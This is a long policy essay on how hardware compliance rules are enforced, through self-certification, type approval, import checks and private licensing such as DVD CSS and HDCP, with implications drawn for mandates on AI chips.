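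Large carmakers have a lot to lose from a recall, and they expect to be in business for decades. Self-certification is riskier when small firms can enter and leave a market cheaply. Electronic logging devices, which record how long truck drivers have been at the wheel, show some of the difficulties. Drivers may work only a limited number of hours, and some would like a device that lets them hide the extra ones, so a noncompliant product can be worth more to a buyer than a compliant one.

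The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) began to require electronic logging devices in December 2017. It gave companies that already used an older kind of recorder two more years to switch. The rule exempts some drivers, including those who rarely have to keep logs and those whose trucks have engines from before model year 2000. It places the obligation on the trucking company, which must choose a device from FMCSA's public list. The maker lists a device by registering it and certifying that it complies.

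For years FMCSA added devices to its list without testing them first. If it found a problem, it had to notify the maker and allow a response before removing the device. Trucking companies then usually had up to 60 days to replace it. After that, an inspector could treat a driver still using the device as having no proper log and order the driver off the road.

FMCSA has revoked dozens of devices from a list that has run to hundreds. That number may reflect how often the agency looks as much as how many devices are bad. When a device is revoked, trucking companies that bought it in good faith from the list have to pay for a replacement, while the maker may have little left to lose.

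A company that lost its listing could also try to register a similar product under another name. EU type approval addresses this by requiring authorities to reject a resubmitted design if the changes are too small to make it a new type. In December 2025 FMCSA announced an overhaul of its vetting, with closer review of applications and checks for fraud before a device is listed. This brings the system closer to prior approval, although makers still certify their own devices.

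Canada is stricter and requires an accredited third party to test and certify each logging device. Its list is much shorter than the American one. Some of that difference must come from Canada's smaller market, but the cost of certification probably also discourages firms that would have been willing to self-certify a device that might not pass a test.

### The Volkswagen software

The most famous failure of vehicle approval involved Volkswagen diesel cars that had passed their emissions tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of using software to cheat. The software detected laboratory tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it reduced their effect. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including roughly 8.5 million in the EU.

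Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The official laboratory tests couldn't have revealed this, because the cars met the limit whenever their software detected a test.

Prior approval failed in the United States too. Carmakers there certify their own compliance with safety standards, but the emissions rules require a certificate from the EPA before a car can be sold. Both the EPA and the European authorities had approved Volkswagen's cars, and both systems already banned this kind of software.

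The European system was also slow to correct its mistakes. Normally, only the country that had approved a car could withdraw the approval, and the Commission couldn't fine the maker. A national authority might be reluctant to act against a major employer, or to admit that its own approval had been wrong.

The EU responded by adopting Regulation 2018/858, which gives other authorities more power to intervene. The Commission must now run its own tests, in laboratories and on the road, and it can't use the technical service that did the original approval test. Carmakers must give qualified outside testers the data they need to repeat the official tests. The Commission must also assess the work of national approval authorities, normally once every five years.

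The regulation extends the ban on cheating to everything that type approval covers. A carmaker may not design any part of a vehicle to perform differently in a test if that part would break the rules in normal use. If the Commission orders corrective action, it can fine the company up to €30,000 per vehicle, unless a member state has already penalized it for the same offense. For the 8.5 million European Volkswagens, the maximum would have been €255 billion, far more than the company could have paid. Any fine must be proportionate, but the limit is high enough to deter even a very large carmaker.

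That depends on someone finding the violation. The Joint Research Centre's *European market surveillance of motor vehicles* reports the results of the Commission's emissions tests in 2022, so the Commission is using its new testing power. National authorities also check cars that have been on the road for some time. The Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen's *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* (2025) covers laboratory tests and road tests with portable equipment.

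### Checking a sample and checking what people buy

The tests before approval show that a few cars met the rules when tested. To find out whether the factory keeps building them that way, an authority has to take more cars from production. The EU regulation requires this at least once every three years, unless the rules for a particular requirement set another interval. These checks take place at the manufacturer's premises, and a company could prepare for them.

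Each member state must also test vehicles after they reach the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year and a minimum of five. Euro NCAP, which runs independent crash tests, estimates that Europeans bought about 13.4 million cars in 2025. If all of them had been sold in the EU, the rule would require about 335 tests, of which about 67 would have to cover emissions. That is few tests for all the models on sale, though authorities can focus on models they suspect of breaking the rules.

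One test can be enough to catch a carmaker that has left a feature out of every car of a model. If the feature is missing from only one car in a hundred, a single random test will miss the problem 99 percent of the time. Authorities would need to test 69 cars of that model, about a fifth of all the tests in this example, to have an even chance of finding one without the feature. A large carmaker would gain little from cheating on so few cars, so poor quality control is the more likely cause.

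Volkswagen's method was more profitable because it affected every car, and the component it weakened was present and could pass inspection. An authority can check for an eCall unit by opening the car or placing a test call, and a carmaker has no obvious reason to build a unit that works only during the test. But Volkswagen had something to gain from weakening pollution controls on the road. When a maker or owner would prefer a required feature not to work, an inspector needs to test it in conditions the device can't detect as a test.

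## What does import certification stop, and what does it miss?

Import certification lets a government enforce its rules at customs, which an imported car or phone must clear before a dealer can sell it. Someone must declare that the goods meet the rules, and customs officers can hold or refuse the shipment if the declaration is missing or looks false. This gives the government some power over foreign makers with no factory or assets within its reach. But officers can inspect only a small share of what arrives, so they usually rely on what the importer tells them.

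### What happens at the port

In the United States, the obligated party is normally the importer of record, the person or firm that files the entry papers and owes any duty. This can be the owner or buyer of the goods, or a licensed customs broker acting for them. For most commercial shipments, the importer also needs a bond as a financial guarantee. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) often releases goods before every check is complete. If it later finds a violation, it can order the importer to bring the goods back, or collect on the bond if the importer has already sold them.

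Customs officers mostly enforce other agencies' standards. They can check for a certificate, but they usually need the agency that wrote the rule to decide whether a toy contains too much lead or a radio transmits on the wrong frequency. If that agency's rule has an exemption, customs has to honor it.

Anyone importing a car files NHTSA's form HS-7 and checks the box that explains why the car may enter. A new car from a large manufacturer normally has its self-certification label, so the border check adds little. A recent car without the label generally has to come in through a registered importer, a company that NHTSA has approved to modify foreign cars. The company posts a bond of 150 percent of the car's dutiable value and has 120 days to bring the car up to standard. Congress created this system in 1988, after Americans had begun importing tens of thousands of cars a year built for other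 markets.

The form also has a box for vehicles at least 25 years old, which don't have to meet the safety standards. Americans have used this exemption to import small Japanese pickup trucks. Several states then refused to register these trucks for road use, even though customs had to admit them.

### The end of the FCC's import form

Importers of radio devices once had to declare to the FCC that each shipment met its conditions for entry. At ports without electronic filing, they attached a paper declaration, Form 740, to their customs papers (FCC, 2015). The FCC decided that year to suspend the declaration requirement from July 2016 because CBP was introducing a new filing system that could not accept the FCC's data.

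The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) abolished the suspended form, effective November 2, 2017. The Commission had found no evidence that the form did much to deter illegal imports, and the growing number of imported devices had made filing a large burden. The Commission could also get more information about products from other sources, including CBP's database.

Although the form is gone, the importer, the party receiving the goods, or their broker must still determine that each device meets one of the conditions for entry, usually that it has an equipment authorization. According to the rules as republished by CustomsMobile, the government can refuse entry to a device that meets none of them, or order the importer to return it to the port. For a year after entry, the FCC can also demand the evidence behind the determination. It expects brokers to protect themselves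 by refusing shipments that nobody else will take responsibility for.

A phone can therefore enter the country without anyone sending the FCC a declaration. A customs officer can look up its FCC ID, but may have to open the box to find it. In July 2026 the FCC considered requiring the ID on the outside of packages, which would help CBP identify and seize devices without one. Sony and the trade group ITI opposed the idea, and the Commission left it for later.

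### Electronic certificates for consumer products

While the FCC was dropping its import declaration, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) was planning to collect more data at the border. Since July 8, 2026, importers of the products it regulates have had to file certificate data electronically with CBP. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *CPSC introduces program for importers requiring certificates of compliance* (2026) gives e-bikes as an example.

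The certificates predate the change, and Foley & Lardner's *CPSC eFiling Begins July 2026* notes that the same products still need one. A certificate names the importer or other firm that certifies the product, lists the safety rules that apply, and gives the date and place of manufacture and testing. For children's products, an outside laboratory whose accreditation CPSC has accepted must do the tests. For other products, the importer can rely on a "reasonable testing program", which is closer to self-certification.

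CPSC used to ask for a certificate only after its staff had chosen a shipment to examine. CPSC's *Certificates of Compliance* (2025) explains that certificate data will now help staff choose which shipments to examine. Software combines the data with customs records and gives each shipment a risk score.

Suppose 10,000 shipments arrive in a day, 200 of them break the rules, and inspectors have time to examine 100. If they choose at random, they will find about two of the bad shipments. If they use data to identify a group of 1,000 shipments that contains half of the bad ones, 100 random inspections within that group will find about ten.

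But this advantage depends on dishonest importers not learning how to look safe. If 90 of the 100 bad shipments in the high-risk group start using data copied from a reputable product, only ten will be left among the group's other 910 shipments. Inspectors who keep searching that group will find about one bad shipment a day, fewer than if they had chosen at random. To notice the change, they would have to keep inspecting some shipments at random.

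The program took a long time to build. Congress authorized electronic filing in 2008, and CPSC proposed it in 2013. Eight companies took part in a first pilot in 2016 and 2017, and 37 in a second that began in 2023. For goods that pass through a foreign-trade zone, a site inside the country that customs treats as outside it for duty purposes, importers have until January 8, 2027 to comply (Nordqvist 2026, *US product safety e-filing rules reach foreign-trade zone shipments in January*). Governments that want certificates for AI chips might move faster because there are far fewer importers, but they would still need a standard for the certificates to refer to.

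### Lawful exemptions

Import rules generally let in some noncompliant goods on purpose, because a laboratory can't test a foreign device for compliance until somebody has imported one. The FCC's exemptions are fairly generous, and in July 2026 the Commission proposed narrowing them for equipment on its Covered List of security risks.

| Reason for importing an unauthorized device | General limit | Proposal for Covered List equipment |
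| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and product development | 4,000 of each model, or more with approval | 40 of each model, or more with approval |
| Trade shows | 400, or more with approval | No exemption |
| Activity before sales begin | 12,000 | No exemption |
| Personal use | Three | No exemption, though the FCC asked whether to bar only some types |
| Export only | No fixed number | Still allowed |
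| Use by the US government | No fixed number | Still allowed, and extended to devices for developing government products |

Importers can currently use the testing exemption to decide whether a device suits the market. The Commission said this made no sense for equipment that nobody may sell. It also proposed to end a separate exception that lets shops sell unauthorized phones that work only outside the United States. The 4,000-unit limit would remain for equipment that isn't on the list.

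An exemption of that size would be a serious gap in a mandate for AI chips. If each chip cost $30,000, an importer could bring in $120 million worth of a single model by claiming the chips were for testing. A limit would have to be based on the exempt chips' total computing power, and officials would need a way to confirm that the chips later left the country or went out of use.

### Parcels and sellers with no address

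Small parcels are hard to police because each takes inspectors about as much attention as a large shipment but contains much less. In January 2025 CPSC wrote that millions of low-value shipments were entering the United States every day under an exemption from duty. Its port staff couldn't reliably tell which ones held dangerous products. The United States suspended the exemption for all countries in August 2025, but inspectors still have to handle the goods one parcel at a time.

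The new filing rule applies to shipments of any size. CBP doesn't collect entry data for international mail, so the importer has to enter the certificate in CPSC's own registry before the parcel arrives. A seller who skips this step may go unnoticed, since there is no customs entry to compare with the registry.

Online sales also make it less clear who the importer is. If someone orders a device from a foreign website, the buyer may be the importer, and the FCC lets an individual import up to three unauthorized devices of certain kinds for personal use. The seller may still have broken the ban on marketing the device, but a foreign seller may have no assets in the United States for the government to seize.

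One response is to hold the marketplace responsible. In July 2024 the CPSC decided that Amazon was a distributor of the products it stored and shipped for other sellers, not just a carrier. In March 2025 Amazon challenged that interpretation in court. The FCC cited the CPSC's decision when it extended its own marketing rules to online marketplaces.

The FCC has also proposed making someone in the United States liable for every certified device. At present, this is required only for devices authorized through a supplier's declaration. The holder of a certification can be abroad, and the Commission says applicants have repeatedly given false names and addresses for the US agents they must name. In 2024 it proposed fining Eken, a Chinese maker of video doorbells, about $735,000 in one such case.

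Under the July 2026 proposal, the importer would be liable if the manufacturer was outside the United States, unless a retailer or another firm agreed to take on that role. Whichever firm held the role would share full liability with the foreign holder of the certification, and would have to be able to produce documents, witnesses and money for an investigation. The US arm of Hytera, a company on the Covered List, supported the idea when the FCC raised it earlier. No other commenter addressed it.

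The proposed rule would probably help against sellers who use established importers. But because it sets no minimum for the liable party's assets, a dishonest seller could still set up a small US company and abandon it when the FCC made contact. Requiring a bond, as NHTSA does for registered importers, would make that tactic more expensive.

A domestic importer can also file false papers, or genuine papers based on bad tests. The FCC says that in one year it removed 28 entities from its authorization system for improper conduct or security risks. CPSC has started to treat counterfeit safety marks as trade fraud, according to EconoTimes' *CPSC Casts Counterfeit Safety Marks as a Trade Fraud Risk* (2026). The agency counted 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, covering about 26 million products. That total includes products whether or not their papers were false, so it is weak evidence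 of how often importers lie.

### The recorder that wasn't a recorder

Catching every illegal shipment at customs would not have kept the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 effective, because the law's definition left out the devices that buyers were about to choose. The act dealt with digital audio tape recorders, which Japanese companies had developed in the 1980s. These recorders could copy a compact disc with almost no loss of quality, and then copy the copy. Music companies feared an endless chain of perfect copies, and songwriters sued Sony in 1990.

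Congress enacted a compromise between the electronics and music industries. Consumers could copy music for their own use, manufacturers and importers paid a royalty, and recorders had to include copy control. Under the text published by the U.S. Copyright Office, no person shall "import, manufacture, or distribute" a digital audio recording device without copy control. The rule therefore covered foreign companies that built factories in the United States as well as domestic companies that imported nothing. Copyright owners could sue for up to $2,500 per device.

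The standard method was the Serial Copy Management System. A digital recording carried a marker showing whether it was under copyright and whether it was an original. A compliant recorder could make any number of copies from a protected original, but it marked each one as a copy, and compliant recorders would not duplicate a marked copy. The law also accepted an equivalent system that worked with this one, or any other system that the Secretary of Commerce certified.

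The act covered a device only if its recording function was designed or marketed primarily for making private copies of digital music. Personal computers had many other uses, so the act didn't require them to have copy controls. Its definition of a "digital musical recording" also excluded any object that contained computer programs, which ruled out nearly every hard drive. This seemed to matter little in 1992, because an hour of music on a compact disc takes up more than 600 megabytes and few home computers had that much storage. By the late 1990s, drives were much larger, and the MP3 format could shrink the music to about a tenth of its size.

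In October 1998 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, a portable player that cost less than $200 and had no serial copy control. Owners copied songs to a computer, then moved them to the player by cable. The trial court thought the Rio was a recorder under the act but refused to stop its sale. The Rio had no digital output for making further copies, and, according to Internet Library's summary of the ruling, the court believed the royalty could make up for any harm.

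The appeals court also refused, but on the broader ground that the act didn't apply to the Rio. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc.* (1999), Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain reasoned that a covered device must be able to copy a digital musical recording, either directly or from a transmission. The Rio could copy only from a computer's hard drive, which wasn't a digital musical recording because it also held programs. Nor could the Rio record from a broadcast. The RIAA objected that any manufacturer could now avoid the law by passing music through a computer. The court accepted that this might be true but concluded that Congress had written the law that way.

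A court later extended the exception to cars with built-in hard drives that copied songs from compact discs without a separate computer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love with My Car* explains that these systems fell outside the act because the drive that stored the copies contained programs as well as sounds. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020. A maker could thus build a machine for copying music and avoid the copy-control requirement by storing the copies on such a drive.

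Buyers moved to computers with disc burners and to players such as Apple's iPod, which went on sale in 2001. The act probably didn't cause this shift, since computers and MP3 players were more convenient than tape. But the shift left copy control in the older kinds of recorder while most copying happened elsewhere. A mandate for AI chips that depended on what a chip was "primarily" for would have a similar weakness, because a vendor could sell much the same processor as a graphics card. A definition based on computing performance would be harder to avoid, although regulators would have to update it as chips improved and buyers learned to combine smaller ones.

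### Goods made and used elsewhere

Import rules protect the market that adopts them. If the United States required location verification in every imported AI chip, it could keep out Huawei chips that lacked the feature, but Huawei could still sell them in China. The rule would also do little about chip smuggling, since smugglers are trying to get chips into China and may never bring them through a US port.

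Unlike a rule about sales, an import condition would cover in-house chips that a company brings into the United States from a foreign factory. It would miss chips that the company sends directly to its data centers in other countries. It would also miss chips made in American factories, so Congress would have to regulate domestic manufacture to cover them, as it did for audio recorders.

A rule in one large market can spread if it is cheaper for makers to build a single version for the whole world. This is more likely when the feature costs little and buyers elsewhere don't mind it. Carmakers and phone makers have long built different versions for different countries, and a chip vendor whose foreign customers distrusted location checks would have a strong reason to do the same. Huawei would have even less reason to comply, since it would lose few sales if the United States barred its chips.

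## How did private licensing bodies make rival manufacturers comply?

A country's import rules affect only manufacturers that ship there, but a private license can also apply to those that don't. In the 1990s, film studios and electronics companies agreed on copy protection for DVDs. Within a few years, factories in Japan, Taiwan, China and the United States were building players to the same rules, although no government had ordered them to. A manufacturer that refused could still sell a player, but it wouldn't play the films buyers wanted to watch.

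The DVD companies formed a licensing cartel, meaning they jointly controlled a technology that others needed and licensed it only on common terms. This can be legal, though it raises questions of competition law.

### Keys in exchange for promises

Matsushita and Toshiba developed the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts films on DVDs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the bargain behind CSS in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc.* (2009). Studios were afraid to release films in a format that anyone could copy perfectly, while electronics and computer companies wanted protection that wouldn't add much to the cost of their products. In 1999 the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), the three industries' licensing body, took over CSS licensing. Film companies got five of its twelve board seats, consumer electronics makers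 got three, computer makers got three, and one seat was open to others.

Under CSS, the studio scrambles the film with a title key and puts that key on the disc, encrypted with a disc key. A diagram published by Tech Insider shows that the disc also carries many encrypted copies of the disc key, one for each player key. A licensed player unlocks the disc key with its own player key, then the title key, and finally the film. In a computer, the DVD drive also stays locked until the playing software identifies itself with a secret code.

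A manufacturer gets a player key by signing the license. It chooses from 14 product categories, pays an annual fee, and promises to keep the technology secret and follow the specifications. DVD CCA doesn't negotiate the terms, and it sends the specifications only after the manufacturer signs. More than 300 companies had accepted these terms by 2009.

The license ties playing films, which buyers want, to restrictions that many of them would rather avoid. Princeton CITP's *Inside the DVD Procedural Specifications* (2004) examined the 48 pages of rules that DVD CCA made public. Players had to enforce region codes, which stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another. Makers had to design players to resist tampering. A player also couldn't send a film to an analog output at a higher resolution than the disc's, even if the studio was willing.

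Princeton CITP argued that no software player could fully meet the tampering rule, because a skilled person with ordinary programming tools can work out what any program does. If so, every maker of software players was in breach, and DVD CCA could choose which ones to pursue.

DVD CCA could also change the rules after a company had signed. Licensees normally had 18 months to adopt a change, or about 60 days in an emergency if the change didn't require a major redesign. Each product had to meet the rules in force when the factory made it, so a company couldn't avoid a new requirement by continuing to build an old model, which carmakers could do under the first eCall rule.

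### Binding factories abroad

CSS checks every player each time someone inserts a protected disc, in any country where studios sell such discs, so it doesn't depend on customs inspections. A Chinese company that sold players only in China would still need a key if its customers wanted to watch licensed Hollywood DVDs.

The license also controlled the supply of parts. Under DVD CCA's *CSS License Agreement*, a company could sell finished players to anyone, but it could sell decryption chips only to other licensees and authorized resellers. A small factory that bought its chips therefore had to sign the license too. Few companies designed these chips, so restricting their sale was a convenient way to enforce the license.

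A foreign company that signed the license also agreed to let California courts hear claims by film studios, which could sue without waiting for DVD CCA. A company with no assets in the United States might still ignore a judgment, but it would risk losing its chip supply and its American customers.

Some chip makers broke the rules, presumably because unlicensed factories were good customers. In April, The Register (2005) reported that ESS, a California chip company accused of selling to unlicensed manufacturers, had agreed to stop. Later that year the studios sued two Taiwanese chip makers, Cheertek and Sunplus. According to a press release carried by Widescreen Review, a testing laboratory at the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) had found both supplying unlicensed companies.

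The Sunplus case ended in April 2006 with the sixth injunction against a chip maker. CDRinfo's *Court Orders DVD Chip Makers to License CSS Protection* (2006) reported the MPAA's announcement that court orders now bound all the major DVD chip makers. The studios had needed a court order against every major supplier, which suggests that breaches had been common.

The studios then turned to player manufacturers. They sued two Chinese licensees, Gowell and Nanjing Wanlida, for allegedly selling players without the required protection, Courthouse News reported. A federal court permanently barred Wanlida from violating the license and, as Circuits Assembly reported, let the studios test its new products before they went on sale. This gave the studios something close to type approval over Wanlida's players.

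### What makes the license enforceable

The keys and methods were trade secrets. A licensee could give the keys to only three employees for each product category unless it told DVD CCA in advance that it needed more. For each serious leak, DVD CCA could claim a fixed sum in damages without proving its actual loss. The sums are confidential, but the contract capped a licensee's total liability, so a large company might have been able to afford them.

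An injunction was a greater threat because it could take a product off the market. By signing the license, each company accepted that a breach would cause irreparable harm, which made it easier for DVD CCA to get an injunction. In urgent cases, DVD CCA's board could also suspend a license during a lawsuit.

Patents applied even to companies that had never signed a license, and they remained valid after a secret leaked. But they expire after about 20 years and apply only in the countries that grant them. Each licensee also promised not to enforce patents essential to CSS against other licensees, so no licensee could charge its fellow licensees for the right to comply.

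Studios could in principle revoke a player key by leaving it off new discs, but this might be impractical if the manufacturer had sold many players. Suppose someone extracts a key that all five million of a manufacturer's players use. Revoking it would stop all of them from playing new films, even though their owners had done nothing wrong. The studios would lose those households as customers, and anyone with the stolen key could still unlock older discs.

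In 1998 Congress added section 1201 to title 17 of the US Code. The section, *Circumvention of copyright protection systems* (2011), bans making, importing or selling products designed primarily to bypass a measure that controls access to copyrighted works. The law generally doesn't require an electronics maker to respond to any particular protection measure. A company can therefore legally build a player that doesn't support CSS discs, but can't sell one that unlocks them without permission. This let DVD CCA and the industries behind it write the technical rules, while federal law deterred companies from avoiding the license.

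High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) works similarly on the cable between a player and a screen. Intel developed it and licenses it through a subsidiary. A player sends protected video only after the television proves it has valid secret keys, so a television without them may show a blank screen or a lower-resolution picture. The requirement spread this way from film distribution to companies that made only displays. HDCP also handles revocation better than CSS because every device has its own identifier. New discs can carry a list of identifiers to reject, so the licensor can cut off one compromised device without disabling the manufacturer's other products.

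### When the secrets leaked

In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. According to Proskauer's *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Bunner*, he reverse engineered CSS to write it. Accounts at the time traced the breach to a licensed software player whose key was poorly hidden. Because CSS was weak, programmers also found ways to unlock discs without a player key, so revoking the leaked key couldn't restore the system.

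DVD CCA sued Andrew Bunner for revealing trade secrets by posting DeCSS online. In August 2003 the California Supreme Court ruled for DVD CCA on the free-speech question (SCOCAL, *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner*, 2003). But the next year an appeals court threw out the preliminary injunction because DeCSS had spread so widely that it probably no longer contained a secret.

Section 1201 was more useful to the studios because it doesn't require secrecy. In 2000 a federal court in New York used it to bar the hacker magazine *2600* from distributing DeCSS, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001. But Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen, and the American ruling couldn't remove copies of the program from other countries.

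321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs, argued that someone who buys a disc has a right to decrypt it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) reported that a federal court in California disagreed, because the right to watch a film doesn't include a right to decrypt it. Ordinary players could decrypt discs because their makers had licenses. The company also argued that CSS, the encryption system used on DVDs, was no longer effective because the keys were easy to find. The court rejected this too, comparing it to saying that a deadbolt doesn't lock a door if burglars can buy skeleton keys.

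HDCP had an even more serious leak in September 2010, when someone anonymously published its master key. Intel confirmed that the key was genuine. The licensor used it to generate each device's secret keys, so anyone who had it could create new device identities faster than the licensor could revoke them. This made the revocation lists much less useful. Researchers had warned in 2001 that keys from about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct the master key. Intel said that using the leaked key in practice would require building a chip, and that it could sue companies that did so. Newer versions of HDCP use different encryption.

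Before a leak, an unlicensed company may be unable to build a working product. Afterwards it can build one but may be unable to sell it openly, so the licensing body has to find someone to sue to keep unlicensed products out. This is much easier with companies that have brands, offices and contracts with large stores than with anonymous programmers who give software away.

Licensed manufacturers mostly kept to the copying rules, probably because using leaked keys would have saved them little more than an annual fee while putting their chip supply and their whole DVD business at risk. They also lost few sales by complying, since their large competitors faced the same restrictions.

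Manufacturers were less strict about region codes. Owners of many players could turn off the region check by pressing a sequence of buttons on the remote control, and shops in Europe and Australia openly advertised multi-region players. Buyers there wanted American discs, so a player that ignored the codes was worth more to them. Princeton CITP found that the licensing body had written special tamper-resistance rules for region coding, so it had apparently expected this problem, but the rules were not enough to make compliance uniform.

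### Two licensees that allowed copying

Kaleidescape, a CSS licensee, sold an expensive home system that copied DVDs to a server so that owners could watch their films without finding the discs. Customers had to promise to copy only discs they owned, but the system couldn't detect whether a disc was borrowed or rented. The first systems shipped in August 2003, and DVD CCA sued the company in December 2004.

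The parties disagreed over whether Kaleidescape was bound by the General Specifications, which, according to DVD CCA, required the disc to be in the machine during playback. Kaleidescape had received the specifications only after signing, and the documents it had signed never mentioned them by name. A trial judge ruled in 2007 that the specifications weren't part of the contract. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *DVD Copy v. Kaleidescape* (2009) because Kaleidescape had promised to follow specifications that DVD CCA would send later.

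The trial court found in 2012 that Kaleidescape had breached the license. In June 2014, DVD CCA announced a settlement under which an injunction took effect that November. Kaleidescape had a plausible reading of the contract, and by then it had stayed in the market for more than 11 years after shipping its first systems, longer than many electronics products last.

The delay had already encouraged the software company RealNetworks to try something similar. After Kaleidescape won at trial, RealNetworks used Kaleidescape's product as a "blueprint" for RealDVD, which copied films to a computer's hard drive.

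RealNetworks began selling RealDVD for $29.99 on September 30, 2008. A court stopped sales three days later and issued a preliminary injunction in August 2009. The company argued that the studios could sue a licensee only for breach of contract, not under section 1201. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel rejected this argument because the license gave no permission to make lasting copies. She also held that CSS still controlled access for the average consumer even though hackers had broken it.

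RealDVD encrypted its copies more strongly than CSS did, and only RealNetworks' own software could play them. This protected the copies from strangers, but it didn't protect the studios' sales because any number of people could copy the same disc. A group of friends could pass one around and each keep the film.

The digital rights group EFF criticized the ruling partly because large portions of the license were confidential, which made it hard to evaluate the judge's interpretation of it. A public regulation would have avoided that problem. RealNetworks accepted a permanent injunction in April 2010.

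### When Congress required one company's technology

Analog video recorders needed no decryption keys. Macrovision, an American company, sold studios a way to disrupt copying by adding a signal to their tapes. The signal interfered with a recorder's automatic gain control, the circuit that adjusts the strength of incoming video, so a copy would come out dim or unstable. A manufacturer could design a recorder that ignored the signal but still played tapes and recorded broadcasts normally, and Macrovision had nothing to withhold from that manufacturer.

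Congress solved the problem with section 1201(k), which required recorders to respond to the signal. Since April 2000, new VHS recorders made, imported or sold in the United States have had to either block recording of protected material or make a badly distorted copy. The law describes Macrovision's technology without naming the company. The requirement also helped Macrovision, which could charge studios for a signal that nearly every new recorder had to respond to.

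The law also covered a second technology, which added colored lines to copies. Manufacturers that had voluntarily made their VHS models respond to it couldn't remove that response from later versions. Companies entering the market had to include it in their first model, which stopped them from undercutting the manufacturers that already had it.

In return, Congress limited how studios and broadcasters could use the signals. They could block copies of prerecorded tapes and pay-per-view programs, but not recordings of free broadcasts. For subscription channels, they could block only copies made from a recording. The CSS license placed many restrictions on players, but section 1201(k) also restricted copyright owners.

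The mandate exempted professional recorders and used machines, and it exempted Beta recorders until their annual US sales reached 1,000. It applied only to machines that recorded analog signals on magnetic tape, so it did not cover the digital recorders that soon replaced them. An AI chip that needs no outside key is in a similar position to the video recorder, unless someone can withhold the drivers or other software it needs.

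### The competition-law objection

Agreements among rivals raise concerns under competition law because the rivals can use a shared license to raise prices or keep out new products. RealNetworks argued that the studios had used the CSS license to agree among themselves not to allow copying. Without that agreement, it said, each studio could have made its own deal with a company like RealNetworks. Patel dismissed this claim in January 2010, largely because the company's losses came from the court's injunction against an unlawful product. The ruling did not decide whether such an agreement would harm competition if the excluded product were legal.

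The licensors can argue that a common standard lets every disc play on every player, and that one careless manufacturer can expose every studio's films. DVD CCA offers everyone the same terms and charges no per-player royalty. These are good reasons for a common level of security, but not for every restriction. Princeton CITP couldn't find a purpose for the limit on analog resolution. Fred von Lohmann, a copyright lawyer, said Hollywood wanted to make analog connections unattractive so viewers would switch to protected digital ones.

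DVD makers also needed licenses for the patents on the DVD format itself, which had nothing to do with copy protection. Philips, Sony and Pioneer offered their patents together in a pool known as 3C, and Toshiba and several other companies formed a second pool, 6C. In 1998 and 1999 the US Justice Department said it didn't intend to challenge these pools. It relied partly on assurances that the pools would contain only patents essential to the format, and that companies could license patents from each owner separately.

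Two Chinese makers of DVD players, Wuxi Multimedia and Orient Power, nevertheless sued in the United States over the 3C patent pool. The Register's *Chinese manufacturers sue DVD patent pool* (2005) reported their claim that the pool's terms limited their ability to compete. They alleged that it fixed prices and made them pay for patents they didn't need. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2006, according to WilmerHale (2006), the law firm that represented Philips.

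The usual defense of a patent pool is that one license costs less to arrange than many, and that owners of essential patents might charge more in total if they licensed separately. This is persuasive if the patents are essential, but a pool that also includes patents manufacturers could design around removes their reason to look for cheaper alternatives. Some of the patent owners also sold DVD players, so the royalties raised their rivals' costs.

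### China's rival disc

By the early 2000s, Chinese factories made most of the world's DVD players, usually with very small profit margins. Royalties on the format patents took up a large share of the price of a cheap player. Some companies hadn't paid, and in 2002 European customs officers detained shipments of Chinese players at patent owners' request. Unlike CSS keys, the patents thus depended on border checks for enforcement. China's industry association negotiated royalty terms with the patent pools, but many manufacturers still considered the royalties too high.

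In November 2003 Beijing E-World, a consortium of Chinese companies with government support, launched a rival to the DVD called the Enhanced Versatile Disc (EVD). The consortium replaced the DVD's video compression with technology from On2, a small American company, to avoid the usual royalties and offer a sharper picture. On2 and E-World were soon in a legal dispute over their contracts.

EVD did little to free manufacturers from the DVD licenses. The format still relied on some of the same patents because its discs were physically similar to DVDs. Buyers also wanted EVD players to play their existing DVDs, so manufacturers still needed CSS keys. An EVD player could therefore cost more to make than an ordinary DVD player.

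EVD also had few films. Major studios had little reason to release films for a small number of players, and the shortage discouraged shoppers from buying one. In December 2006, 20 Chinese manufacturers announced that they would switch entirely to EVD by 2008, but they kept making DVD players. The threat of a rival format may have helped them bargain over royalties, but it didn't free them from the licensing system.

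In 2009, Warner Bros. released films on a later Chinese format, China Blue High-definition Disc. The format had its own copy protection, so manufacturers that wanted Hollywood films still had to build in the restrictions that came with them.

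## When can a platform owner or a large buyer impose a hardware requirement?

The DVD companies had to act together because no single studio or electronics maker controlled enough of the market to set the rules alone. A company can impose a hardware requirement by itself if manufacturers can't do without its software, its network or its orders. Microsoft used its control of Windows to put a security chip in most new personal computers. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard decide which payment terminals may handle a customer's PIN. Large cloud companies have backed a common security circuit for the chips they buy, though it is less clear that they have forced anyone to use it.

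### The security chip in Windows PCs

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores secret keys and records which software a computer ran as it started. Windows uses it to protect sign-in PINs and help encrypt passwords. Secure Boot, a related feature, lets a PC run only start-up software that carries a trusted digital signature. Microsoft began requiring Secure Boot in PCs certified for Windows 8, released in 2012.

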